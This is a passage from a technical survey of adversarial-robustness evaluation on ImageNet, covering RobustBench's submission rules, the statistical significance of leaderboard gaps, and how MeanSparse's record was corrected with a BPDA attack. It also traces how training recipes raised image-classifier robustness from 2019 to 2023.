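| 400 | 39 | 0.8 |
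| 1,000 | 62 | 1.2 |
| 2,400 | 96 | 1.9 |

The last row shows how many disagreements to expect if two models each had 60 percent robust accuracy and their successes were independent. In that case, pairing brings no benefit. Real models tend to fail on the same photographs, so the number of disagreements is probably much lower.

The top entry's lead of six images over the second would be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed on exactly six images and the first was right on all six. If two equally good models disagree on six images, the chance that one of them is right on all six is 1 in 32. Two separately trained networks almost certainly disagree on far more than six images, so the leaderboard is not good evidence that the first is more robust than the second. The 54-image gap between the ARES-Bench Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L is harder to judge. It would be significant if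 the two models disagreed on fewer than about 760 images.

To settle such cases, evaluators would need to publish which of the 5,000 images each model still classified correctly under attack. The RobustBench result files give only total clean and robust accuracy. But the weights and image identifiers are public, so anyone with a few days of processor time per model could produce the lists.

The attack's randomness has very little effect on the score. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the ResNet-18 with four random seeds, and the standard deviation was 0.01 points, or half an image.

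Neither kind of interval includes differences between training runs. A paired test can show that one network is more robust than another, but showing that one training method is better would require training several networks with each method. That takes a lot of computation on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports that its study took about 20,000 processor-hours.

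### Tuning to the test images

A fixed public subset makes scores comparable, but it also lets developers choose, even unintentionally, the version of a model that happens to do best on those 5,000 images. Suppose a group trains ten equally good versions, and any two of them give different results on 300 images. On average, the highest score will be about 0.4 points above that version's true accuracy, which is three times the gap between the first two leaderboard entries.

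The remedy is to choose the model using other images. Singh and colleagues saved their networks at many points during training and picked the version that was most robust on 4,000 ImageNet images outside the RobustBench subset. They first measured robustness with a one-step attack, but switched to ten steps for their medium and large models because several versions had one-step scores too close to tell apart.

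Evidence on whether such tuning has distorted the rankings is mostly indirect. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues attacked leaderboard models on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, and found that the scores correlated closely with those on the original. For ImageNet, Liu, Dong and colleagues measured clean accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which has 10,000 new photographs in the same classes. Eighteen of their 19 adversarially trained models lost between 11.8 and 13.2 points, and the ranking hardly changed. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 12.6 points, so adversarial training explains little of the drop. These results count against severe overfitting, but they concern either another dataset or clean accuracy.

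A more direct test would attack the leaderboard models on the 45,000 validation images outside the subset. The five models in the AutoAE tests provide a baseline, because they are older than the subset and nobody can have tuned them to it. Their scores on the other 45,000 images, calculated from the two published figures, range from 0.2 points higher than on the subset to 0.5 points lower. A drop of two points in a recent model would suggest that it had been tuned to the subset.

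### Preprocessing and software versions

ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, so every evaluation first resizes and crops them. A common procedure scales the image to 256 pixels and crops the central 224 × 224 square. The attacker then alters the pixel values of the cropped image, not those of the original file. Changing the preprocessing therefore changes both the model's input and the pixels the attacker can alter.

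Croce and colleagues let each developer choose the preprocessing and the input size, which they regard as design choices like the network architecture. They acknowledge that this makes attacks on different models not fully comparable. The perturbation limit is 4/255 for every input size because it applies to each colour value separately.

Software versions can change the measured accuracy even when the stated procedure is the same. When Croce and colleagues extended RobustBench to ImageNet, they found that a model's clean accuracy varied by up to 0.16 points between versions of PyTorch and torchvision, the libraries that run the models and prepare the images. They suspected that small differences in the resizing code were the cause, and they fixed the versions for the benchmark. They did not expect the choice of versions to affect the overall ranking.

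That is reasonable for gaps of a point or more, but 0.16 points is eight images, which is more than the gap between first and second place. Similar discrepancies remain on the leaderboard, which has separate ImageNet tables for adversarial attacks and natural corruptions. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.52 percent in one table and 76.72 percent in the other. For a WideResNet-50-2 from Salman and colleagues, the figures are 68.46 and 68.64 percent.

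### Larger test images

Input size has a much larger effect. A network trained on 224-pixel images can usually process larger ones without retraining, and ordinary classifiers are often more accurate on them. The effect on accuracy under attack is less obvious, because a larger image also gives the attacker more values to change. An image of 320 × 320 pixels has 307,200 colour values, about twice as many as one of 224 × 224, and the attacker may change each one by up to 4 steps.

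Singh and colleagues tested eight of their adversarially trained networks at several resolutions. All eight were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, above their training resolution of 224 pixels, with gains of 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points under AutoAttack. The team also varied the perturbation limit for the ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem. All figures are percentages measured on the RobustBench images.

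| Limit | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean accuracy) | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

Most of the gain at 4/255 comes from better clean accuracy, which rises from 75.9% at 224 pixels to 76.9% at 256 pixels. The attack removes about the same amount at both resolutions, 19.8 points at 224 pixels and 19.6 at 256. Clean accuracy probably improves because random cropping during training makes objects look larger than they do in ordinary test images, and a higher test resolution restores their training size.

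The attacker's advantage shows at larger limits. At 8/255, the attack removes 45.5 points at 224 pixels and 49.3 at 320, while clean accuracy rises by only 1.3, so the model ends up less robust than at its training resolution. In their conference slides, Singh and colleagues add that networks with a convolutional stem lose less at very high resolutions than those that cut the image into separate patches at the input. (Under an L2 limit the comparison is harder, since a fixed budget has to cover more values.)

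Raising the resolution from 224 to 256 pixels gained 1.2 points, or 60 images. That gain would be statistically significant if the change altered the outcome on fewer than about 940 images, which seems likely because the same network was tested on the same photographs at slightly different sizes. The 0.1-point difference between 256 and 288 pixels is too small to show which resolution is better.

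A gain of this size is enough to change the leaderboard's order. The ConvNeXt-B is listed with its 224-pixel score of 56.14 percent, one image behind the Swin-B from ARES-Bench. With the same weights at 256 pixels, it would be 1.1 points ahead, although the Swin-B might also improve with a larger input.

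## The RobustBench ImageNet leaderboard: rules, entries and corrected scores

A model joins RobustBench only if someone submits it, and anyone who finds a stronger attack can lower its score afterwards. Earlier rankings lacked at least one of these features. Croce and colleagues mention two NeurIPS competitions, in 2017 and 2018, that closed at a fixed deadline and so recorded only the best defences at the time. They also mention RobustML, a website that collected robustness claims but left the testing to outsiders, who seldom did any.

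### From submission to ranking

To submit a model, developers first open an issue on RobustBench's GitHub page and fill in a template. They measure clean and robust accuracy with a function from the RobustBench library, then add details such as the paper, the architecture and any extra training data. For ImageNet they also specify the preprocessing. In August 2024, for example, a developer of the MeanSparse method, posting as mrteymoorian (2024), in *[New Model] &lt;Amini2024MeanSparse&gt;*, claimed new records on four leaderboards, including ImageNet's.

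Croce and colleagues require a public paper (a preprint is enough) and the model's weights. Developers who want to keep the weights private can email them to the maintainers, who then list the model on the leaderboard but leave it out of the Model Zoo, the collection of downloadable networks. If developers have run AutoAttack themselves, the maintainers may also list a model temporarily without its weights, but they mark the score as unverified and may remove it later.

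The maintainers then run AutoAttack independently of the developers. The software prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points (ten images on the ImageNet subset) after the gradient attacks have finished. The threshold comes from the k-winners-take-all network, on which Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, the network's robust accuracy fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent. The maintainers mark entries that trigger the warning as potentially unreliable and try further attacks on them.

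Outsiders can submit a lower score for any entry through a second template. RobustBench calls the lowest accepted score the best known robust accuracy and ranks models by it. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, one network scores 71.28 percent under AutoAttack and would rank fifth by AutoAttack score, but it ranks 16th because another attack reduced its accuracy to 64.20 percent. RobustBench also counts small corrections, such as those on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard, where the MALT attack lowered two entries by 0.01 and 0.06 points.

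Under this system, new attacks can lower a score but never raise it. Entries that nobody else attacks keep their AutoAttack score, so two models with the same score may have been tested to very different degrees.

### Three rules of admission

AutoAttack cannot test every kind of defence reliably, so Croce and colleagues restrict the models they accept.

**The gradients must in general be non-zero.** A defence might round every colour value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and APGD has no direction to follow. Attacks without gradients still work, but they are weaker. An evaluator can design a gradient attack that works around the rounding, but each defence needs its own. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence that relied on zero gradients alone and achieved competitive robustness.

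**The forward pass must be deterministic.** A randomised classifier can give the same image different labels on different runs, so whether an attacked image counts as robust depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. If the classifier labels the image correctly 90 percent of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65 percent chance of at least one wrong answer. Randomness also makes the gradients noisy, and averaging them over many runs does not always expose the defence's weaknesses.

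**The forward pass must not contain an optimisation loop.** Some defences search for an image that is similar to the input and that a generative model could have produced, then classify that image. An attacker would have to differentiate through the whole search to get an exact gradient, which takes a great deal of computation or is impossible. Evaluators usually use attacks with losses written for the specific defence instead.

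Croce and colleagues would rather leave out some good defences than list scores that are far too high. They acknowledge that randomisation can improve robustness and that some certified methods depend on it. They also concede that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and say they would relax them if a reliable standard test became available. Many published defences have failed under stronger attacks, so this seems a sensible choice for a ranking, though it makes the leaderboard a poor guide to the whole field.

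### Purification and randomised defences

Diffusion-based purification is probably the most important kind of defence these rules exclude. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images step by step. The defender adds random noise to the input, hoping to mask the attacker's change. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

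The added noise breaks the rule on determinism. The denoising steps create much the same difficulty as an optimisation loop, though strictly they are not one. Suppose the purifier runs its network 50 times per image and the evaluator averages 20 gradients to reduce the noise. A single attack step then takes 1,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion model, and a 100-step attack takes 100,000. Approximating the gradient or averaging fewer runs saves computation but weakens the attack, which tends to make the defence look more robust than it is.

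An AutoAttack score for a purification defence is therefore not comparable with the scores on the leaderboard, even at the same limit and on the same images. Even a plausible score can overstate robustness. One defence for CIFAR images did well under AutoAttack in 2024, until an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence, cut its robust accuracy to 11 percent on CIFAR-10 and 14 percent on CIFAR-100. An ImageNet claim needs the same kind of test before it can count as a record, though the CIFAR results do not show how far its score would fall.

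### The top of the table in May 2026

In 2021 the ImageNet leaderboard for L-infinity changes had six entries. The model list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software had 30 in its May 2026 copy: 29 hardened models and an ordinary ResNet-50, with a robust accuracy of zero, for comparison. These are the first seven:

| Rank | Entry | Architecture | Best known robust accuracy (%) | Images out of 5,000 |
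|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIMIR | Swin-L | 59.68 | 2,984 |
| 2 | Liu, Dong and colleagues | Swin-L | 59.56 | 2,978 |
| 3 | MeanSparse | Swin-L with added operator | 58.92 | 2,946 |
| 4 | MixedNUTS | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 58.50 | 2,925 |
| 5 | Liu, Dong and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48 | 2,924 |
| 6 | MeanSparse | ConvNeXt-L with added operator | 58.22 | 2,911 |
| 7 | Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 57.70 | 2,885 |

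All of the top six entries except MIMIR appear to come from two networks, the Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L from Liu, Dong and colleagues. The two MeanSparse entries are modified versions of these networks. MixedNUTS combines an accurate ordinary classifier with a robust one, which appears to be the same Swin-L.

Neither MeanSparse nor MixedNUTS raises robust accuracy above that of the Swin-L. MixedNUTS is designed to recover clean accuracy, so this is not a failure. MeanSparse, however, was supposed to increase robustness, and for a time it seemed to hold the record.

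### How MeanSparse gained and lost its record

MeanSparse changes a network after training, without altering its weights. It adds an operator at the activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between a network's layers. The operator acts on features, the intermediate values that the network computes from an image. For each channel of features it needs the average value μ and the standard deviation σ, both measured on training images. It then replaces every feature close to the average with the average itself:

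$$
m(a)=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here *a* is the feature's value and α sets the width of the flattened band. Suppose the average is 2.0 and the band extends 0.1 on either side. A feature of 2.03 becomes 2.0. If an attacker pushes it to 2.08, the output is still 2.0. A feature of 2.12 is outside the band and passes through unchanged.

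The idea is that small variations around the average contribute little to correct classification, but an attacker can combine many of them to cause a wrong answer. The operator indeed reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 78.92 to 78.80 percent for the Swin-L, a difference of six images.

MeanSparse's developers first claimed 59.64 percent robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a lead of four images over the record of 59.56 percent. They later claimed 62.12 percent, a lead of 128 images. Sampling error could not plausibly explain the second lead, which is well above even the 96-image threshold for independent models.

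The problem was that the operator's output is constant inside the band, so its gradient there is zero. A gradient attack therefore gets no signal to move a feature from 2.03 towards 2.12, although the output would change once the feature left the band. Features outside the band still pass gradients, so the network as a whole satisfies the rule on non-zero gradients. AutoAttack could find adversarial examples through those features but tended to miss the ones that depended on features inside the band.

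For its CIFAR entries, RobustBench names the attack that lowered the scores: both versions of APGD, combined with BPDA. BPDA stands for backward pass differentiable approximation, a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in their 2018 study of gradient masking. The attack alternates between two calculations:

1. In the forward pass, the evaluator runs the defended network exactly as it is, with the operator in place.
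2. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the evaluator replaces the operator with a smooth function that behaves similarly. The simplest choice for MeanSparse is to pretend that the operator does nothing, so that its derivative is 1 everywhere.
3. APGD changes the image in the direction of this approximate gradient, and the cycle repeats.

The approximation affects only where the attack searches. An image counts as an adversarial example only if the real network, including the operator, mislabels it. A poor approximation can make the attack miss adversarial examples but cannot produce false ones, so a lower score found with BPDA is as valid as one found with exact gradients.

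The model list gives the corrected ImageNet scores but not the attack that produced them. It was very probably the same attack, since the operator and the pattern of results are the same. All figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Dataset and base network | Base network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
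| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56 | 62.12 | 58.92 |

In every row, AutoAttack measures a gain of 1 to 2.6 points, but the stronger evaluation measures a loss. The modified ConvNeXt-L also ends up 13 images below its base network. On ImageNet, the corrected score of the Swin-L with MeanSparse is 160 images lower than its claimed score and 32 images lower than the score of the Swin-L without MeanSparse.

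Nobody seems to have shown that MeanSparse adds robustness on ImageNet, but the losses don't establish that it makes networks less robust. The modified networks faced more attacks than the base networks did, and extra attacks usually find a few more adversarial examples on any model. This could explain the ImageNet losses, but the CIFAR-10 loss of 2.13 points is probably too large.

### How often the standard test misses

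RobustBench's automatic warning did not mark either of the MeanSparse CIFAR-10 entries as potentially unreliable, although AutoAttack overestimated their robust accuracy by 2.18 and 3.14 points. The warning depends on Square Attack, a weak random-search attack, finding adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed. If a defence hides some of its adversarial examples from gradient attacks and random search can't find them either, the warning doesn't appear.

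The CIFAR-10 leaderboard is a useful record of such errors because it is older and larger than the ImageNet one. Of its 99 entries, 16 have a best known robust accuracy below their AutoAttack score, and these fall into two clear groups. Eleven are ordinary adversarially trained networks whose developers had added the MultiTargeted attack to their own evaluations. Their corrections range from 0.01 to 0.13 points. The other five are defences with unusual components:

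| Entry | AutoAttack (%) | Best known (%) | Difference (points) | Marked as unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | 70.08 | 69.71 | 0.37 | no |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 2.18 | no |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 3.14 | no |
| Neural ODE block | 71.28 | 64.20 | 7.08 | yes |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50 | 7.40 | 11.10 | yes |

The warning flagged only the two largest of the five errors. Even an error of 2 or 3 points can decide which model holds the record. If the leaderboards ranked models by AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would lead on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

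The neural ODE case suggests that anyone can check a defence built on a published network by using images made to fool the original network. The developers took an adversarially trained model with a robust accuracy of 66.56 percent and added a block that processes the features by solving a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, the modified model appeared to gain almost 5 points. The evaluators ran APGD on the original model, where the gradients were reliable, and tested the resulting images on the modified one. This transfer attack lowered the modified model's score to 2.4 points below the original's. The check requires no knowledge of how the added component works.

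MixedNUTS is a better example of how to submit an unusual defence. Its developers adapted AutoAttack to their method and reported the lower result themselves, so the leaderboard had the corrected figure from the start. RobustBench records a similar correction for MixedNUTS on CIFAR-100, from 41.91 to 41.80 percent.

Most of the 99 entries have no recorded correction, either because a stronger attack didn't lower the score or because nobody tried one. Still, the small corrections in the first group fit the estimate of a few tenths of a point for ordinary adversarially trained ImageNet models. For a network with an added component, even a lead of several points needs to be confirmed with an adaptive attack.

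### The objection that the attacks are easy to detect

Lorenz and colleagues object to the benchmark for a different reason, arguing that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that a score based on them is therefore a poor measure of robustness in practice. The argument has some force because the L-infinity version of APGD follows only the sign of the gradient and tends to push many colour values to the edge of the permitted range. This adds faint noise across the whole image, including smooth areas such as a clear sky, where a photograph normally has little fine detail. A person may not notice the noise, but a program trained on clean and attacked images can learn to recognise it.

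The usual reply is that an attacker can attack the detector too. White-box testing assumes that the attacker knows the whole defence, and a detector is part of the defence. If *D* is the detector's estimate that an image has been manipulated, the attacker can search for a change that misleads the classifier while keeping *D* low:

$$
\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)
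$$

The constant λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Fooling the classifier while avoiding detection is harder than fooling the classifier alone, and the attacker may fail on some images. A detector could therefore add real robustness, but standard AutoAttack cannot measure how much because it is not designed to avoid detection.

Detectors also reject some clean photographs. If a detector rejects 5 percent of the clean images that the classifier would have labelled correctly, a classifier with 79 percent clean accuracy drops to about 75 percent. RobustBench's definition of robust accuracy does not cover rejected images, so a classifier with a detector would need a different score that counts both false alarms and missed attacks.

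The objection is strongest when robust accuracy is used to predict how often attacks on a deployed system would succeed. RobustBench tests something narrower, which is whether any change within the limit makes the classifier fail. Whether another program could have spotted the change doesn't affect that result.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

The most important method missing from the May 2026 model list is AdvXL, with which Wang and colleagues reported 71.0 percent at the same limit. The best score on the list is 59.68 percent, about 11 points lower. The list leaves out most of the progress since 2023.

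Croce and colleagues note that the full leaderboard includes a few models that are not on this list, either because they have not yet been added to the Model Zoo or because their developers did not want them there. Neither the list nor its notes explains why AdvXL is absent. Submission is voluntary, and testing a one-billion-parameter network takes a great deal of computation, so perhaps nobody submitted the model or completed the test.

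The missing entry is only a weak reason to doubt the result. AdvXL uses very large-scale adversarial training, and corrections to AutoAttack scores have been small for conventional adversarially trained networks. An error of 11 points would be far outside that range. But an independent run by the maintainers would rule out simpler mistakes, such as a wrong perturbation limit or a preprocessing error, and outsiders try to lower the scores of listed models. Until the model is listed, the developers' figure of 71.0 percent is credible but not independently confirmed.

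The list also has no ImageNet table for L2 limits. In 2021 it had 18 L2 entries on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet, and in 2026 its only L2 table is still for CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues set an L2 limit of 0.5 for the CIFAR datasets but propose none for ImageNet, and they do not explain why. One likely reason is that they take their limits from earlier papers, and ImageNet papers have not agreed on an L2 limit as they have on 4/255. For L2 records, readers have to compare scores from individual papers, without a common list of models or an independent AutoAttack run.

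## L-infinity records from ResNet-50 to Swin-L, 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2023, the highest robust accuracy at 4/255 on the RobustBench images doubled, from 29.22 to 59.68 percent. The record networks also became about seven times larger, and their developers changed architecture, data augmentation and length of training, often all at once.

Two papers from autumn 2022 fall between the early convolutional networks and the models of 2023. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained XCiT networks, which combine attention layers with elements of convolutional networks. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained a ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer, which divides the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels.

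The table lists the successive record scores under AutoAttack. The last column gives the earliest date each score is known to have been public, which can be much later than the paper's date.

| Paper | Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Measured by | Score public by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | ResNet-50, Robustness library | 25 | 62.56 | 29.22 | RobustBench | Jan 2022 |
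| Jul 2020 | WideResNet-50-2, Salman and colleagues | 69 | 68.46 | 38.14 | RobustBench | Jan 2022 |
| Sep 2022 | XCiT-L12, Debenedetti and colleagues | 104 | 73.76 | 47.60 | RobustBench | 2023 |
| Oct 2022 | ViT-B/16, Rebuffi and colleagues | 87 | 76.62 | 53.50 | its developers | 2023 |
| Feb 2023 | Swin-B, Liu, Dong and colleagues | 88 | 76.16 | 56.16 | RobustBench | 2023 |
| Mar 2023 | ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 89 | 75.18 | 56.28 | its developers | 2023 |
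| Feb 2023 | Swin-L, Liu, Dong and colleagues | 187 | 78.92 | 59.56 | RobustBench | Aug 2024 |
| Dec 2023 | Swin-L, MIMIR | 187 | 78.62 | 59.68 | RobustBench | May 2026 |

The parameter counts for Swin-L come from Liu, Dong and colleagues, whose figures are about 4 percent lower than those of Singh and colleagues.

AutoAttack appeared in 2020, so the 2019 ResNet-50 must have received its score later. Croce and colleagues list the Swin-L from Liu, Dong and colleagues under February 2023, when the paper first appeared. But Singh and colleagues, in a version of their own paper that cites work from June 2023, call the Swin-B the best model from Liu, Dong and colleagues. The Swin-L was probably added later, so the table places it after the ConvNeXt-B. The MIMIR score may also be later than its paper, because in September 2024 *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024)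 still described the work of Liu, Dong and colleagues as the state of the art.

The ViT-B/16 score is the least certain. Singh and colleagues include it in their table of AutoAttack scores, but they could not test the model because its weights were not available. Rebuffi and colleagues describe their standard evaluation as 40 steps of PGD on the whole validation set, so 53.50 percent may be a PGD score. Even then, AutoAttack would probably lower it by only two or three points, and the model would still have beaten the XCiT-L12.

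### Older models that never joined the leaderboard

The early rows of the table understate the accuracy that was possible at the time. In 2018, Xie and colleagues trained a feature-denoising ResNet-152 for a limit of 16/255. When Liu, Dong and colleagues tested it at 4/255 with AutoAttack, it kept 41.0 percent accuracy on the 1,000 ARES-Bench images, compared with 30.9 percent for the Robustness library's ResNet-50 and 41.7 percent for Salman and colleagues' WideResNet-50-2. So the 2018 network's robust accuracy was probably about ten points higher than that of the network in the table's first row and roughly equal to that of the network in the second.

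In July 2019, Qin and colleagues claimed the state of the art at 4/255, with 47.0 percent robust accuracy under their own untargeted attack. AutoAttack would have given a lower figure. The feature-denoising network scores 7.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD, and a drop of that size would still leave Qin and colleagues' model slightly above the WideResNet-50-2.

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) replaced activation functions that have a sharp corner with smooth approximations. It reports that its largest network, an EfficientNet-L1, beat the previous best by 9.5 points in clean accuracy and 11.6 in robust accuracy. If the previous best was Qin and colleagues' model, with 72.7 and 47.0 percent, the new scores were 82.2 and 58.6. That would put the network close to the 2023 record, but the two cannot be ranked without a comparable AutoAttack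 score.

None of these three models is on the RobustBench list, so part of the steep rise between 2020 and 2023 reflects which models their developers submitted. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers also use a smooth activation function, GELU, as standard, so some of the gain that seems to come from their modern architectures may come from GELU.

### From ResNet-50 to XCiT

Salman and colleagues' 2020 ResNet-50 scores 34.96 percent on the leaderboard, 5.7 points more than the Robustness library's 2019 ResNet-50. The architecture is the same, so the difference must come from training or from chance variation between runs. Wong and colleagues' low-compute ResNet-50 came between the two and never held the record. It scores 26.24 percent, three points below the 2019 model, with a clean accuracy of 55.62 percent.

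Salman and colleagues trained both their ResNet-50 and their WideResNet-50-2 for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) with three attack steps, so these two networks allow a cleaner comparison. Widening the layers raised the parameter count from 25 to 69 million and robust accuracy by 3.2 points. Width therefore accounts for about a third of the 8.9-point difference between the first two rows of the table.

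The XCiT-L12 set the next record, 9.5 points higher, but it is about 50 percent larger than the WideResNet-50-2. The XCiT-S12 (26 million parameters) is nearly the same size as the ResNet-50 and scores 41.78 percent, 6.8 points higher. That gain reflects both the architecture and a new training recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues used heavy weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero, and a perturbation limit that started small and grew during training. They trained with only one attack step, so a stronger training attack cannot explain the gain.

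A ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters, reached 44.40 percent, better than the XCiT-S12, so attention was not essential to the improvement. Both networks were newer designs than the ResNet and used the newer training recipe.

### The same transformer, 19 points apart

Large transformers were at first hard to train adversarially. In *RobustART* (2021), Tang, Gong and colleagues tried standard adversarial training on a ViT-B/16 with the heavy augmentation that works well for ordinary training, and the model did not converge. Augmentation randomly alters training images, for instance by cropping, recolouring or blending them, so that the network cannot just memorise them. Debenedetti and colleagues had similar trouble with ConvNeXt and kept only mild augmentation, such as crops, mirror images and colour shifts.

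A year after the failed run, Rebuffi and colleagues reported 53.5 percent for the same architecture after training it from scratch for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues suggest that the long schedule helped because the learning rate could rise more gradually at the start.

Several groups have trained ViT-B and the similarly sized Swin-B, so their results can be compared with the architecture held fixed. Mo, Wu and colleagues, in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), trained both for only ten epochs to save time. EasyRobust, a software toolkit from Alibaba, includes models with training runs of intermediate length. The "passes" column uses Singh and colleagues' measure of training effort, which is epochs × (attack steps + 1). It excludes any ordinary training done beforehand.

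| Model | Trained by | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per image | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Mo and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 60 | 34.40 |
| ViT-B | EasyRobust | 90 | 3 | 360 | 43.02 |
| ViT-B | Singh and colleagues | 50 | 2 | 150 | 50.02 |
| ViT-B | Rebuffi and colleagues | 300 | 2 | 900 | 53.50 |
| Swin-B | Mo and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 60 | 38.30 |
| Swin-B | EasyRobust | 90 | 3 | 360 | 48.10 |
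| Swin-B | Liu, Dong and colleagues | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 56.16 |

Training changed the score by 19 points for the ViT-B and by 18 for the Swin-B, far more than the gap between the two architectures in any comparable pair of rows.

Mo and colleagues measured 38.61 percent for their Swin-B and called it a new state of the art, although the XCiT-L12 had appeared a month earlier. Their two additions to ordinary adversarial training raised the Swin-B's accuracy by only 0.7 points, but the ViT-B's by 5.8. Comparing their Swin-B with the later one therefore mostly shows the effect of training for only ten epochs, and little about their method.

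Training length does not fully explain the differences in robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B needed fewer than half as many passes as EasyRobust's and scored seven points higher. They started from a network already trained to classify clean images and used heavy augmentation. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a ViT-B for 300 epochs with three attack steps, which took more training effort than Rebuffi and colleagues' model, but scored about four points lower. Their 49.7 percent was measured on the ARES-Bench images, which tend to give higher scores than RobustBench's. The available descriptions of the two recipes do not explain the gap.

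### Taking apart the gain of a small ConvNeXt

Singh and colleagues give the most useful breakdown, because they added one change at a time to several networks. They trained with two-step APGD, and their starting setup used random initial weights, random crops as the only augmentation, and 50 epochs. All figures are robust accuracies in percent on the RobustBench images.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S | ViT-S with stem |
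|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| + start from a clean-trained network | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

The convolutional stem in ConvNeXt-T has two layers of 3 × 3 convolutions that each halve the resolution and together add 0.1 percent to the number of parameters.

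The finished ConvNeXt-T with a stem scores 49.46 percent. It is only slightly larger than Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, at 34.96 percent, so size explains little of the 14.5-point difference. The table suggests this division:

- 2.6 points from the new architecture, including the stem;
- 4.6 points from starting with a clean-trained network;
- 5.3 points from heavy augmentation;
- 2.0 points from the longer schedule.

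Each change's share of the gain depends on the order in which Singh and colleagues made the changes. Heavy augmentation failed when they tried it on a ConvNeXt with random weights, so its 5.3 points depend on starting from clean-trained weights. It makes more sense to treat heavy augmentation and the clean-trained start as a joint gain of about ten points. The architecture's share is probably too low, because the ResNet-50 had 400 passes per image in training, while the basic ConvNeXt-T had 150 and still did better.

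Augmentation raised both ConvNeXts by about five points but did not improve the ViT-S within 50 epochs. The ViTs gained more than the ConvNeXts from the longer schedule. Singh and colleagues' explanation is that augmentation makes the task harder, and that networks like the ViT, which keep the same resolution throughout, need longer training to benefit.

Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from networks trained on clean images from the ordinary ImageNet-1K set. Starting from networks trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, changed the scores by +0.2, −0.4 and −0.3 points in three tests. The benefit seems to come from a good starting point, not from the extra data.

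With three attack steps instead of two, the small ConvNeXt reached 50.16 percent. This beat the XCiT-L12, the leaderboard's best model six months earlier, though the ConvNeXt had just over a quarter as many parameters.

### The ARES-Bench recipe

ARES-Bench includes models built with ordinary training, pretraining on larger datasets, self-supervised learning (training without labels) and adversarial training. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested them against attacks and on ten sets of unattacked photographs and drawings, to see whether different kinds of robustness go together. They trained 12 of the 19 adversarially trained models themselves and took the other seven from earlier work, so the benchmark also compares the new recipe with older ones on the same images.

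Liu, Dong and colleagues trained with three PGD steps, each two thirds of the perturbation limit, which is enough to move a colour value across its whole permitted range. The Swin, ViT and ConvNeXt models trained for 300 epochs unless they started from pretrained weights. For the ResNets, the group used 95 epochs and a different optimiser, because they found some of the newer techniques unsuitable. Their ResNet-50 reached 34.1 percent on the ARES-Bench images, less than the 36.9 percent of Salman and colleagues' three-year-old model. The group's records therefore came from combining modern architectures with a recipe built for them, rather than from a general advantage in adversarial training.

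To find that recipe, they trained a Swin-S from scratch and added the components one by one:

| Components | Robust accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | |
| + RandAugment (random image transformations) | 49.7 | +1.0 |
| + Mixup | 54.9 | +5.2 |
| + label smoothing | 55.4 | +0.5 |
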